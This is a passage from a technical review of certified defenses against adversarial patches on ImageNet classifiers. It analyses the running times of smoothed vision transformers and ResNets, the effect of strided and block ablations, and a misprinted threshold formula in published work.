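The average number of tokens rises by 18% from the first width to the second and by 30% from the second to the third. But ViT-B's time stays the same and then nearly doubles, while ViT-S's time rises by almost half and then stays the same.

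Each figure probably comes from timing strips at a single position and multiplying by 224. A 25-pixel strip touches two tile columns at half of the alignments and three at the other half. If the timed strip touched two for ViT-B and three for ViT-S, that would explain the figures in the table. The times for voting with a fifth or a tenth of the strips are also exactly a fifth and a tenth of these figures, which suggests they were calculated rather than measured separately.

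If this is right, the error is small at the main width. If ViT-S takes 14.0 seconds with two tile columns and 20.6 with three, the correct average at width 19 would be 14.8 seconds, 6% more than the table shows. At width 25 it would be 17.3 seconds, less than the table shows.

### How much of the speedup comes from dropping tokens

Smoothed transformers were 5 to 22 times faster than smoothed ResNets of similar size. ViT-S, for instance, was 10.7 times faster than ResNet-50, which took 149.5 seconds for the same batch.

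Part of that advantage exists without any masking, because ViT-S also classifies whole images faster, in 0.40 seconds per batch against 0.67. Dividing the two gives a factor of 1.7. The rest comes from dropping tokens: 224 whole images would take ViT-S 89.6 seconds, and the strips took 14.0, a factor of 6.4. The same division works for the largest pair:

| Comparison | Total speedup | Lead on whole images | Gain from dropping tokens |
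|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S over ResNet-50 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B over WRN-101-2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

In the smallest pair, ViT-T is only 5.9 times as fast as ResNet-18. If dropping tokens speeds up ViT-T about as much as the other transformers, ViT-T would be slightly slower than ResNet-18 without dropping.

ViT-S's speed lead over ResNet-50 on whole images depends on the hardware and software. When Chen and colleagues ran both networks on all 224 masked images without dropping any tokens, ResNet-50 was faster, taking 69.0 seconds against 87.1 for ViT-S. Their times include preparing the data, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the factor of 1.7 is not a general property of the two architectures. The saving from dropping tokens follows from the token count, so it should hold on most GPUs that have enough work to do.

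### What a ResNet could save by skipping the mask

The ResNets in this comparison had no equivalent of token dropping. ResNet-50 took 149.52 seconds at each of the strip widths 19, 25 and 37, almost exactly 224 times as long as it took on a whole image. The tenfold speedup therefore comes from comparing a transformer that skips the masked area with a ResNet that processes all of it.

The simplest remedy is to cut out the strip and give the ResNet an image 19 pixels wide and 224 tall. Convolutions work on images of any size, and the certificate would still hold because the crop contains no pixels from outside the strip. ResNet-50 halves the width of its input five times, so its feature maps would be 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 positions wide, compared with 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 for a whole image. That is an eleventh as many positions in the early layers and a seventh as many in the late ones, so the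 computation should fall by a factor of between 7 and 11.

At that rate, ResNet-50 would take between 13 and 21 seconds instead of 149.5, compared with 14.0 for ViT-S, so the transformer would lose most of its speed advantage. ViT-B would still be two to three times as fast as WRN-101-2, because it was already much faster on whole images. These are estimates from operation counts, and a GPU may process very narrow maps less efficiently than full-width ones.

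Cropping would also change the network's predictions, so the cropped version would need its own training and accuracy tests. Cropping might help, because the final average would cover only positions inside the strip instead of 49 positions that mostly lie under the mask. But 18 of the 224 strips run off the right edge and continue on the left, so a cropped version would have to join the two pieces, creating a seam that is not in the photograph. A transformer avoids this problem because its position codes identify which side each tile came from.

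There seems to be no published timing of a ResNet run on cropped strips. Metzen and Yatsura mention cropping as an alternative to their defense but reject it as requiring too much computation, because the number of passes would still grow with the number of votes. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang and colleagues timed a ResNet-50 strip vote at 1.5 images per second. The same GPU handled 295.5 whole images per second, which at 224 full-image passes per vote would give 1.3 images per second. The measured speed is close to that, so this version evidently also processed the masked area.

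Sparse convolution, which skips the parts of a map that contain only zeros, would not change the ResNet's predictions. *EvConv* (2023) applies it to event cameras, sensors that record changes in brightness. Its layers process only the difference between the current input and the previous one, and a mask marks the regions they can skip because the difference is zero.

The same idea could work for strips. The network would process an all-black image once and then, for each strip, update only the values that differ. But the region that differs widens with every layer of filters. For a strip in the middle of the image, it is 53 pixels wide after the first of ResNet-50's four stages and 109 after the second, and it covers the full width before the end of the third. The later stages would therefore save little or nothing, which probably limits the overall gain to about a factor of two. Cropping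 would save much more, but it would require retraining.

Convolutional networks can also use less computation by sharing work between overlapping regions, as Metzen and Yatsura's single-pass classifier, BagCert, does. BagCert processes 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, reports that it takes 7 minutes to process 50,000 ImageNet images. That is 8.6 seconds per 1,024 images, faster than either ViT-S or ViT-B with every strip, although on different hardware.

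A transformer cannot reuse computation across overlapping strips as easily. After the first attention layer, the vector for a tile depends on what else is in its strip, so the same tile has a different vector in each strip. With 19-pixel strips, the network processes every tile 34 times. BagCert is fast but much less accurate on ImageNet, so it is not a straightforward replacement.

### Packing several strips into one pass

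Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes with what they call isolated band unit self-attention. They cut the image into adjacent strips, or bands, and process them together, but let each token attend only to tokens in its own band.

With 19-pixel strips, the first pass contains the strips that start at columns 0, 19, 38 and so on up to 209. Each later pass shifts them all by one more pixel, so 19 passes cover every starting column. In general, for an image w pixels wide and strips b pixels wide, each pass holds about w/b strips, and b passes replace w. Here 15 of the passes hold 12 strips and the other four hold 11, for a total of 224.

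The certificate requires tokens to attend only within their own band. Otherwise, a patch in one band could change the labels of all the others in the same pass. Each band also needs its own class token to produce its own label.

Packing the strips into 19 passes instead of 224 leaves the total number of tokens about the same, so it doesn't add a twelvefold saving to the one from token dropping. Dropping already reduces the 224 strips to 6,664 tile tokens per image, and packing distributes these over the 19 passes, about 351 in each. Each packed pass takes more compute than a pass on a whole image, which has 196 tokens, because a tile on the border between two bands has to appear in both, with a different part masked each time.

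The measured gains are accordingly similar. Chen and colleagues compared their packed network, ECViT, with an ordinary ViT-B that processes every token, again on 1,024 images. The last column gives the gain from dropping alone in the experiments of Salman and colleagues:

| Strip width | ViT-B, all tokens | ECViT | Gain with ECViT | Gain from dropping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 136.8 s | 16.6 s | 8.2 | 6.8 |
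| 25 | 136.8 s | 22.7 s | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 37 | 136.8 s | 40.5 s | 3.4 | 3.6 |

ECViT gains slightly more at the narrowest width and slightly less at the other two. A batch this large already keeps the GPU busy, so packing can improve speed only slightly. Between widths 19 and 37, ECViT's time rises 2.4-fold, although the number of tokens rises only 1.5-fold and the number of passes 1.9-fold, so the time depends on more than the token count.

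### Small batches and unequal token counts

Packing is more useful when there are few images. A GPU performs thousands of operations at once, and a single strip with 28 tokens does not use its full capacity. Removing tokens then reduces the computation without reducing the running time.

Xiang and colleagues timed their own versions of two defenses on an RTX A4000 workstation GPU: ECViT with 37-pixel strips, and the masked-autoencoder voting defense of Li, Zhang and Xie. Their version of the voting defense needs 3,938 billion operations per image, equal to 224 whole-image passes, so it processes every token. Their ECViT needs 921 billion, as expected if it processes 224 strips separately and drops the masked tokens.

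| Setting | All tokens | ECViT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per image | 3,938 billion | 921 billion | 4.3 |
| Time for one image at a time | 1,637 ms | 1,594 ms | 1.03 |
| Images per second in batches of four | 0.8 | 2.25 | 2.8 |

When the model processed one image at a time, removing three quarters of the computation reduced the running time by 3%. ECViT took about 7.1 milliseconds per strip, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary ViT-B on a whole image. This suggests that the rewritten ECViT processes its strips one after another and leaves out the packing, which may make the original look slower than it is.

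They also ran the public code for the smoothed ViT of Salman and colleagues with 37-pixel strips and measured 0.8 images per second. An ordinary ViT-B on the same GPU processes 191.7 images per second, so 224 passes per image with all tokens kept would give about 0.86 images per second. Either they ran the code without token dropping or the dropping had no effect. The first explanation is more likely because larger batches did not change the result. Either way, the 0.8 figure does not reflect the speedup that dropping achieved on the A100.

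A defender who has only one image can fill the GPU by processing its strips as a batch. The difficulty is that a batch normally requires every sequence to have the same length, while 19-pixel strips have either 28 or 42 tile tokens. There are several ways around this:

- With many images, each batch can contain the strip at the same position from every image. All of these have the same number of tokens.
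- With one image, the defender can sort the strips by length. At a width of 19, this gives one batch of 196 strips with 28 tokens and another of 28 strips with 42.
- The defender can add dummy tokens to the shorter strips and tell the attention layers to ignore them. Bringing all 224 strips up to 42 tokens raises the total by 41%.
- A strip 17 pixels wide always touches exactly two tile columns, and one 33 pixels wide always touches three, so at these widths the lengths never differ.

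Sorting takes almost no compute and seems the best choice for a single image. It provides most of the benefit of packing without changing the attention layers.

### Aligning strips with tiles, and pruning visible tokens

Letting strips start only at tile boundaries reduces computation the most. ViT-SRF, the *PatchCURE* architecture that confines attention to small groups of tiles, uses this restriction. Its groups do not overlap, so it processes each tile once and covers the whole image in a single pass.

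ViT-SRF processed 195.2 images per second with groups of two columns, the equivalent of 32-pixel strips. The ordinary ViT-B processed 191.7, so dividing the attention into these groups did not slow the model. With groups of one column, ViT-SRF processed 190.4 images per second. Groups of 2 by 2 tiles were slower, at 166.7, because each of the 49 groups needs its own class token and the network has to rearrange more data.

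The drawback is that only 7 or 14 strips remain instead of 224, which makes a vote much coarser. *PatchCURE* hides parts of the resulting feature map and compares the labels instead of taking a vote. This requires repeating only the final layers, which take little computation.

Other methods remove tokens that are visible but unimportant. *PatchDropout* cites one such method, EViT, which merges the tokens that receive little attention. On whole images, EViT runs 50% faster and loses 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. A defender could apply such a method to the 28 tokens of a strip, although a narrow strip probably has fewer unimportant tokens than a whole image.

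The certificate would still hold as long as the network selected each strip's tokens for removal using only that strip. If it ranked the tokens once for the whole image and used that ranking for every strip, a patch could influence which tokens remain in strips it does not touch, and the limit of 50 affected votes would no longer hold.

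## Using fewer strips, and using square blocks instead

Dropping tokens reduces the computation for each strip, but the classifier still has to label 224 strips, and neighbouring strips are nearly identical. Two 19-pixel strips that start one column apart share 18 columns. Salman and colleagues therefore also tried labelling only every s-th strip, where s is the stride. With s = 10, the strips start at columns 0, 10, 20, ..., 220. This leaves 23 strips and cuts the computation almost tenfold.

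For ViT-B with 19-pixel strips, the results were:

| Stride | Strips | Standard accuracy | Certified, 1% patches | Certified, 2% patches | Certified, 3% patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 45 | 69.0% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 23 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% |

Dropping nine tenths of the votes lowers ViT-B's certified accuracy against 2% patches by only 1.4 points. Striding does not depend on the architecture, and the same change reduced the other five networks' accuracy by between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Li and colleagues found a similar loss of 1.5 points with their masked-autoencoder checkpoint. Against 1% patches, however, ViT-B loses 6.9 points, and its results for 1% and 2% patches become identical. Both the larger loss and the identical results come from how the threshold is rounded.

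### The threshold for evenly spaced strips

The strips that a patch can touch all start within a run of m + b − 1 consecutive columns. With a stride of s, only one column in s is a start. A run of L columns contains at most L/s evenly spaced starts, rounded up, so

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets stand for rounding up. The winner still needs a lead of more than 2Δ. With 19-pixel strips, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 10, Δ is 50/10 = 5, and the lead has to exceed 10 of the 23 votes. If only two labels get votes, 17 to 6 is enough and 16 to 7 is not.

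The appendix to the 2021 version of the paper by Salman and colleagues gives a different formula, ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which leaves out the strip width b. This formula is correct only when b equals s, so that the strips lie edge to edge. With a stride of 1, it gives Δ = m, or 32 instead of 50 for a 32-pixel patch. The error may come from a change of notation, since *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* uses s for the strip width, and its formula is therefore m + s − 1.

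A defender who used the printed formula would issue false certificates. With 37-pixel strips and a stride of 10, for example, it allows for five touched strips when a 32-pixel patch can touch seven. The reported accuracies, though, follow the formula that includes b. In the table below, each cell lists the values for patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels, and the accuracies are for ViT-B:

| Strip width | Stride | Δ with b included | Δ as printed | Certified accuracy |
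|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10 | 5, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 5 | 36.9%, 36.9%, 31.4% |
| 25 | 10 | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 5 | 40.9%, 35.2%, 29.8% |
| 37 | 10 | 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 5 | 41.3%, 36.1%, 30.8% |
| 19 | 5 | 9, 10, 12 | 6, 8, 9 | 40.6%, 37.7%, 32.0% |
| 37 | 5 | 12, 14, 15 | 6, 8, 9 | 41.9%, 36.4%, 33.5% |

In the first row, all six networks show a tie between the two smaller patches, as the full formula predicts. The printed formula predicts a tie between the two larger ones. The sizes of the drops also fit the full formula. Each increase of one in Δ brings a drop of between 5 and 6 points at a stride of 10, and about 3 points at a stride of 5. The error is therefore most likely a misprint that did not affect the experiments.

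The same arithmetic explains an anomaly in the results of Li and colleagues. Their checkpoint beats the DeiT transformer of Salman and colleagues in 26 of the 27 certified accuracies they compare. The exception is 37-pixel strips with a stride of 5 against 3% patches, where their checkpoint scores 32.9% and DeiT scores 33.5%. But Li and colleagues used patches 40 pixels wide, while the DeiT figures are consistent with a width of 39. The extra pixel raises Δ from 15 to 16, which at this stride should lower certified accuracy by about 3 points, more than enough to reverse the order.

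### The seam

The formula for Δ assumes even spacing, but 224 is not a multiple of 10. The last strip starts at column 220, only four columns before the strips wrap round to column 0, where the first one starts. Because of this wrapping, a patch near the left edge can touch strips that start on both sides of the narrow gap.

A 32-pixel patch that occupies columns 0 to 31 touches six strips, although the formula allows for five. Four of them start at columns 0, 10, 20 and 30. The other two wrap round from the right edge of the image. The strip that starts at 210 reaches column 4, and the one that starts at 220 reaches column 14.

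A single extra strip can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the vote is 17 to 6 and the patch is assumed to touch at most five strips. Switching five votes can cut the lead by at most 10, so the lead of 11 is enough for the image to pass. But if the patch touches six strips that all voted for the winner, and the attacker switches those votes to the rival class, the rival wins 12 to 11.

The correct count is easy to derive. Call the gap at the seam r, which is 4 here. If k neighbouring strips include the seam, their first and last starting columns are (k − 2)s + r apart. The patch can touch all of them only if that distance is at most m + b − 2, so

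Δ = 2 + ⌊(m + b − 2 − r)/s⌋

where these brackets mean rounding down. For 19-pixel strips at a stride of 10, this gives 5, 6 and 7 for the three usual patch sizes, instead of 5, 5 and 6. At a stride of 5, where the last strip also starts at 220, it gives 9, 11 and 12 instead of 9, 10 and 12.

There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- The stride can be a divisor of 224, such as 2, 4, 7, 8, 14 or 16. The spacing is then even all the way round.
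- The defender can count directly, by listing the strips that each possible patch position touches and taking the largest number. With 193 horizontal positions and 23 strips, this takes almost no computation.
- The defender can leave out the strip that starts at column 220. The gap at the seam then grows to 14 columns, and since no gap is smaller than 10, the ordinary formula is safe again. The remaining 22 strips still cover every column.

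Salman and colleagues describe strips that wrap round and a stride that keeps every s-th strip. Taken literally, this produces the uneven seam. Their reported accuracies must follow the formula for even spacing, because the results for 1% and 2% patches tie at a stride of 10 and otherwise would not. The construction as printed is flawed, but whether the accuracies are too high depends on how the experiments handled the last strip. The certificates are sound if the experiments left it out, or cut strips off at the right edge in the strided runs.

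If the strips did wrap unevenly, a 32-pixel patch would need Δ = 6, the value already used for the published 39-pixel results, which come from the same votes. ViT-B's certified accuracy at a stride of 10 would therefore be 31.4% instead of 36.9%. Metzen and Yatsura's check, which tests each patch position separately, would probably lose less accuracy, because a 32-pixel patch touches six strips at only 11 of its 193 horizontal positions.

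### Why certified accuracy does not change smoothly

Salman and colleagues observed that certified accuracy can rise as well as fall when the stride increases. Fewer strips by themselves should make the result slightly worse, since the vote is coarser. But the required lead, as a share of all votes, jumps up and down with the rounding. For 19-pixel strips and 32-pixel patches, it works out as follows:

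| Stride | Strips | Δ, even spacing | Lead must exceed | Lead must exceed, allowing for the seam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 50 | 44.6% of votes | 44.6% |
| 5 | 45 | 10 | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| 7 | 32 | 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 23 | 5 | 43.5% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 16 | 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 14 | 4 | 57.1% | 57.1% |

Strides of 5 and 10 look unusually good under the ordinary formula because both divide 50, so nothing is lost to rounding. A 23-pixel patch has m + b − 1 = 41, which a stride of 10 rounds up to the equivalent of 50. This raises the required lead from 36.6% of the votes to 43.5%, which accounts for most of the 6.9 points lost. The small loss against 2% patches is therefore partly due to a lucky match between the stride and the patch size, and a defender should not expect it at other sizes.

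Rounding also changes which strip width is best. When every strip is used, ViT-B does best with 25-pixel strips for all three patch sizes. With a stride of 10, the best width is 37 pixels against 1% patches and 19 pixels against the other two sizes. For a 23-pixel patch, widening the strips from 19 to 25 pixels leaves Δ at 5, so the base classifier gets more of the image without raising the threshold, and certified accuracy rises from 36.9% to 40.9%. For a 32-pixel patch, the same change raises Δ from 5 to 6, and certified accuracy falls from 36.9% to 35.2%.

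A defender can avoid losing votes to rounding by choosing the width and the stride together. With strips 17 pixels wide and a stride of 8, m + b − 1 is 48 for a 32-pixel patch, which is exactly six strides. Because 8 divides 224, the strips also stay evenly spaced across the seam. The winner then needs a lead of more than 12 of the 28 votes, or 42.9%. The published results don't include this combination, and the slightly narrower strips might reduce accuracy somewhat, but it would still be a more natural choice than a stride of 10.

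Standard accuracy does not depend on a threshold, so it changes much less. When the stride increases from 1 to 10, ViT-B's standard accuracy falls by one point with 19-pixel strips and by 0.6 points with 37-pixel strips, which overlap more with their neighbours.

### Voting over square blocks

A block ablation shows the base classifier a square of side b instead of a strip. The block can start at any pixel and wraps round in both directions, so a 224 by 224 image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 of them. A patch touches a block only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. There are m + b − 1 ways to do each, so

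Δ = (m + b − 1)²

The number of touched blocks is large, but so is the number of votes. Salman and colleagues found blocks of 75 by 75 pixels to be among the best on ImageNet. Against a 32-pixel patch, they compare with 19-pixel strips as follows:

| | 19-pixel strips | 75-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image visible | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| Votes | 224 | 50,176 |
| Votes a patch can touch (Δ) | 50 | 11,236 |
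| Lead must exceed | 44.6% of votes | 44.8% of votes |
| Average number of tile tokens | 30 | 32 |

A block thus shows the base classifier a third more of the picture for practically the same required lead. Even so, Salman and colleagues found that blocks certified up to 5 points less than strips with ViT-B, after trying block sizes from 55 to 115 pixels and strides of 7, 10 and 14. Rounding might explain part of this gap, since strides of 7 and 14 both raise the required lead for 75-pixel blocks to 50%. But blocks still did not beat strips when they used all 50,176 blocks of that size, where there is no rounding.

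The base classifier must therefore be worse at labeling blocks. Levine and Feizi had found the same on MNIST, where their network was substantially more accurate on strips than on blocks, even though the strips contained slightly fewer pixels. Blocks do not miss the object more often, since an object 100 pixels square appears at least partly in 60% of the 75-pixel blocks and 53% of the 19-pixel strips. A more likely reason is that a strip runs from the top of the image to the bottom, so it often crosses the object's full height and includes what lies above and below it, whereas a block shows only one area, which may contain just fur or grass. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

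Li and colleagues offer a separate argument against squares, but their mask hides a square of about 200 by 200 pixels and shows the rest. Because the square wraps around, the visible area is a cross made of one vertical and one horizontal band, each 24 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch touches about 43% of these crosses, so the winner would need a lead of more than 86% of the votes. They conclude that a mask for this kind of defense should span the image's full height or width. Their calculation rules out wide crosses, but it is not evidence against block ablations, whose threshold is no worse than that of strips.

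For certified detection, where the defense only has to raise a warning, squares work better than full-height bands because they hide less of the image. Li and colleagues certified 77.7% of ImageNet images when they hid squares of 2 by 2 tiles, and 74.5% when they hid bands two tiles wide. Squares took 0.92 seconds per image, versus 0.11 for bands, because a square has to slide in two directions.

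### What blocks cost

Sliding the block in two directions is also the main reason that voting over blocks takes so much computation. CIFAR-10 images have only 1,024 blocks each, so Levine and Feizi could label all of them. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier has to label 224 times as many blocks as strips. Token dropping helps about as much as it does for strips. Salman and colleagues report that it makes ViT-S 4.85 times faster on 75-pixel blocks. With that speedup, labeling one block from each of 1,024 images takes about 0.08 seconds, and labeling all 50,176 blocks for each of those images would take about 70 minutes.

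Salman and colleagues then add a stride of 10 in both directions and state that the resulting ViT-S is only 2.8 times slower than an undefended ResNet-50. This does not fit their own timings. ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds per batch, and 2.8 times that is 1.9 seconds, enough time for about 23 blocks. But there are 23 starting positions along each side of the image, so the full grid has 23 × 23 = 529 blocks. Those would take about 44 seconds, or roughly 65 times as long as ResNet-50. They appear to have divided the computation time by the stride as if the blocks moved in only one direction.

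Elsewhere in the appendix, they seem to make the same mistake and understate their own speedup. They found that a stride of 18 certifies about as many images as a stride of 1, and describe this as an 18-fold speedup. But a stride of 18 leaves 13 × 13 = 169 blocks out of 50,176, so the saving is almost 300-fold.

Rounding may explain why a stride of 18 does so well. With 75-pixel blocks and a 32-pixel patch, m + b − 1 is 106, just under six strides of 18. The ordinary formula then gives Δ = 6 × 6 = 36, so the lead must exceed 42.6% of the 169 votes, slightly less than when every block is used. Strides of 17 and 19 both require 50%. But 18 does not divide 224, and the seam runs along both the horizontal and the vertical direction. If the blocks wrap round, a patch five pixels from the top and left edges touches 7 × 7 = 49 blocks rather than 36, and a sound threshold would be 58%. A stride of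 14 divides 224 and requires a lead of more than 50% of 256 votes.

Even with correct counts, blocks certify no more images than strips against square patches, whether the stride is 10 or 18. ViT-S takes 14 seconds to process all 224 strips. It takes about three times as long to process the 529 blocks at a stride of 10, and about the same time as the strips to process the 169 blocks at a stride of 18.

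### Blocks and the shape of the patch

Blocks have one advantage that these comparisons leave out, because Salman and colleagues certified only against square patches. Strips are weak against wide, flat patches. For blocks, width and height count equally, and Δ becomes the product of (width + b − 1) and (height + b − 1). The required leads for 19-pixel strips and 75-pixel blocks are:

| Patch (width × height) | Strips | Blocks |
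|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 44.6% of votes | 44.8% of votes |
| 64 × 16 | 73.2% | 49.5% |
| 16 × 64 | 30.4% | 49.5% |
| 32 × 224 | 44.6% | 94.6% |

All but the last of these patches have the same area. A defender who knows only the area, and must allow for a 64 by 16 pixel patch in either orientation, would need a lead of 73.2% with strips but only 49.5% with blocks. That difference could easily outweigh the 5 points that blocks lose against square patches. But blocks are nearly useless against a full-height patch.

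## Accuracy and running time on ImageNet against undefended models

In 2021, Salman and colleagues concluded that smoothed vision transformers had become "a viable alternative" to undefended classifiers. The claim covers both accuracy and speed, so a fair test must use the same model for both. The table gives their ImageNet results and the time each model takes to process 1,024 images on an A100 GPU, excluding the time to load them.

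| Model | Strip width | Stride | Standard accuracy | Certified, 1% patches | Certified, 2% patches | Certified, 3% patches | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | – | – | 76.1% | none | none | none | 0.67 |
| Undefended ViT-B | – | – | 81.7% | none | none | none | 0.95 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-S | 19 | 1 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
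| Smoothed ViT-S | 19 | 10 | 62.2% | 30.3% | 30.3% | 25.2% | 1.4 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 19 | 1 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 19 | 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.15 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 37 | 1 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 37 | 10 | 72.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% | 30.8% | 5.87 |

The 1.4 seconds for ViT-S is a tenth of its time with every strip, which is consistent with their statement that this version takes about twice as long as ResNet-50. The certified accuracies at a stride of 10 assume evenly spaced strips, and an uneven seam would lower those for 2% patches by about 5 percentage points.

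### Which model supports which claim

Salman and colleagues make three comparisons with an undefended ResNet-50. They write that smoothed ViT-B is only 3% less accurate, that smoothed ViT-S is only 2 times slower, and that smoothed ViT-B is only 5 times slower. All three statements are correct, but they describe three different configurations. The next table measures each smoothed model against ResNet-50 and against the undefended version of the same transformer:

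| Smoothed model | Points below ResNet-50 | Points below the same network undefended | Time relative to ResNet-50 | Time relative to the same network undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, width 19, stride 10 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| ViT-B, width 19, stride 10 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| ViT-B, width 37, stride 10 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 8.8 times | 6.2 times |
| ViT-B, width 19, stride 1 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 47 times | 33 times |
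| ViT-B, width 37, stride 1 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 88 times | 62 times |

The ViT-B that comes within 3 points of ResNet-50's accuracy takes 88 times as long to run. The ViT-B that takes five times as long is 8 points less accurate than ResNet-50, and the ViT-S that takes twice as long is 14 points less accurate.

The best compromise between accuracy and running time is ViT-B with 37-pixel strips and a stride of 10. It is 3.5 points less accurate than ResNet-50 and takes about nine times as long. Salman and colleagues list this configuration only in their appendix, although it supports their method better than any smoothed model in their main table. In the limitations section of the 2022 conference version, they call smoothed transformers "slightly slower" than standard models, which understates the slowdown of even the fastest ones.

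Whether a factor of nine matters depends on the use. At these rates, an A100 processes about 1,500 images per second with ResNet-50, 174 with the compromise configuration and 17 with the most accurate one. A video camera typically delivers 25 to 30 frames per second, so the most accurate configuration could not keep up with a single camera, while the compromise could in principle serve five or six. These rates are for large batches, and the same GPU would process fewer images per second if each result were needed before the next frame arrived.

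### The choice of undefended model

ResNet-50 is a weak baseline for a smoothed ViT-B. It has 26 million parameters against 86 million, and the version with 76.1% accuracy is an older public checkpoint. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang and colleagues trained the same architecture with a newer recipe, again on ImageNet alone, and reached 80.1%. The best smoothed ViT-B is 2.9 points below the older checkpoint and 6.9 points below the newer one.

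Someone who runs a ResNet-50 today and has much more computation available could switch to a smoothed ViT-B, losing about 3 points of accuracy and gaining a guarantee on many images. Switching to an undefended ViT-B would instead gain 5.6 points and take only 1.4 times as long to run. The guarantee therefore lowers accuracy by the difference between these two options, which is 8.5 points with 37-pixel strips and 12.4 with 19-pixel strips when every strip votes. With a stride of 10, the differences grow to 9.1 and 13.4 points.

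The undefended ViT-B mislabels about 18 of 100 unattacked images, and the smoothed versions mislabel 27 to 32. The defense therefore increases errors on ordinary photographs by half to three quarters, so calling the accuracy "comparable" is a stretch.

Smoothing reduces accuracy less for larger transformers. With 19-pixel strips and a vote over every strip, the loss is 19.8 points for ViT-T, 16.2 for ViT-S and 12.4 for ViT-B. The pattern is less clear for the residual networks, which lose 19.1, 24.7 and 17.5 points from smallest to largest, but the middle one, ResNet-50, was probably poorly trained on strips. If the trend for transformers continues, a network larger than ViT-B would come closer to the accuracy of its undefended counterpart but would take longer to run.

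### Against the certified defenses of 2021

Smoothed transformers compare much more favorably with earlier certified defenses. The fastest ViT-B in the table takes 3.15 seconds, almost the same as the 3.05 seconds that Salman and colleagues measured for PatchGuard, the most accurate earlier method on ImageNet. PatchGuard uses a convolutional network with small receptive fields and masks suspicious features before predicting a label.

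| Defense | Standard accuracy | Certified, 1% patches | Certified, 2% patches | Certified, 3% patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, set for 1% patches | 55.1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, set for 2% patches | 54.6% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, set for 3% patches | 54.1% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Smoothed ViT-B, width 19, stride 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% |

PatchGuard requires the defender to choose a patch size in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is even slightly larger. The smoothed ViT-B needs no such setting and certifies more images at every patch size. Even if the uneven spacing of the strips reduced its certified accuracy for 2% patches to 31.4%, it would still be 5 points ahead of the best PatchGuard version.

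It is less certain that a smoothed ViT-B matches PatchGuard in speed than that it is more accurate. Salman and colleagues found that PatchGuard takes 4.6 times as long as an undefended ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues, using a different GPU, found that it takes only 1.7 times as long. They measured 177.4 images per second for PatchGuard and 295.5 for ResNet-50. On hardware like theirs, PatchGuard might well be faster than a smoothed ViT-B.

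Salman and colleagues also describe their models as up to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier certified defenses. This is true relative to a ResNet-50 that votes on every strip, which takes 149.5 seconds, while ViT-S with a stride of 10 takes 1.4 seconds. But a factor of ten comes from the stride, and a ResNet could skip strips too. Earlier single-pass defenses were already fast, so the improvement over them is in accuracy.

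### ECViT

The most accurate strip vote of the founding period is ECViT, the transformer that Chen and colleagues trained in 2022 to reconstruct the surroundings of a strip. With 37-pixel strips and every strip voting, the two sizes perform as follows:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified, 1% patches | Certified, 2% patches | Certified, 3% patches | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
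| ECViT-S | 69.88% | 35.03% | 29.74% | 25.74% | 23.5 |
| ECViT-B | 78.58% | 47.39% | 41.70% | 37.26% | 40.5 |

ECViT-B supports the claim of comparable accuracy far better than the 2021 models do. Its standard accuracy is 2.5 points above the older ResNet-50 checkpoint and about 3 points below the undefended ViT-B in the first table. Chen and colleagues tested it on all 50,000 validation images, so chance variation in a figure like 41.70% is about 0.2 points. Its 3.5-point lead over the smoothed ViT-B with strips of the same width is therefore too large to be due to chance, though the two teams trained their networks differently.

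The 40.5 seconds is not directly comparable with the A100 times, because Chen and colleagues used older V100 GPUs and included the preparation of the images. Their time for an ordinary ViT-B is also unexpectedly short. They report 136.75 seconds to process all 224 masked images in full, or 0.61 seconds for each pass over 1,024 images, while Salman and colleagues needed 0.95 seconds for the same pass on the newer GPU. Lower numerical precision or the use of several GPUs at once could explain the difference.

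Ratios within each experiment are more informative. If an undefended ViT-B would need roughly 0.61 seconds in the setup of Chen and colleagues, ECViT-B takes about 66 times as long. The ratio for the smoothed ViT-B with 37-pixel strips is 62. ECViT thus closes most of the accuracy gap but hardly any of the speed gap. Skipping strips would presumably help ECViT as much as it helps other networks, but Chen and colleagues report no results with a larger stride.

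### CIFAR-10

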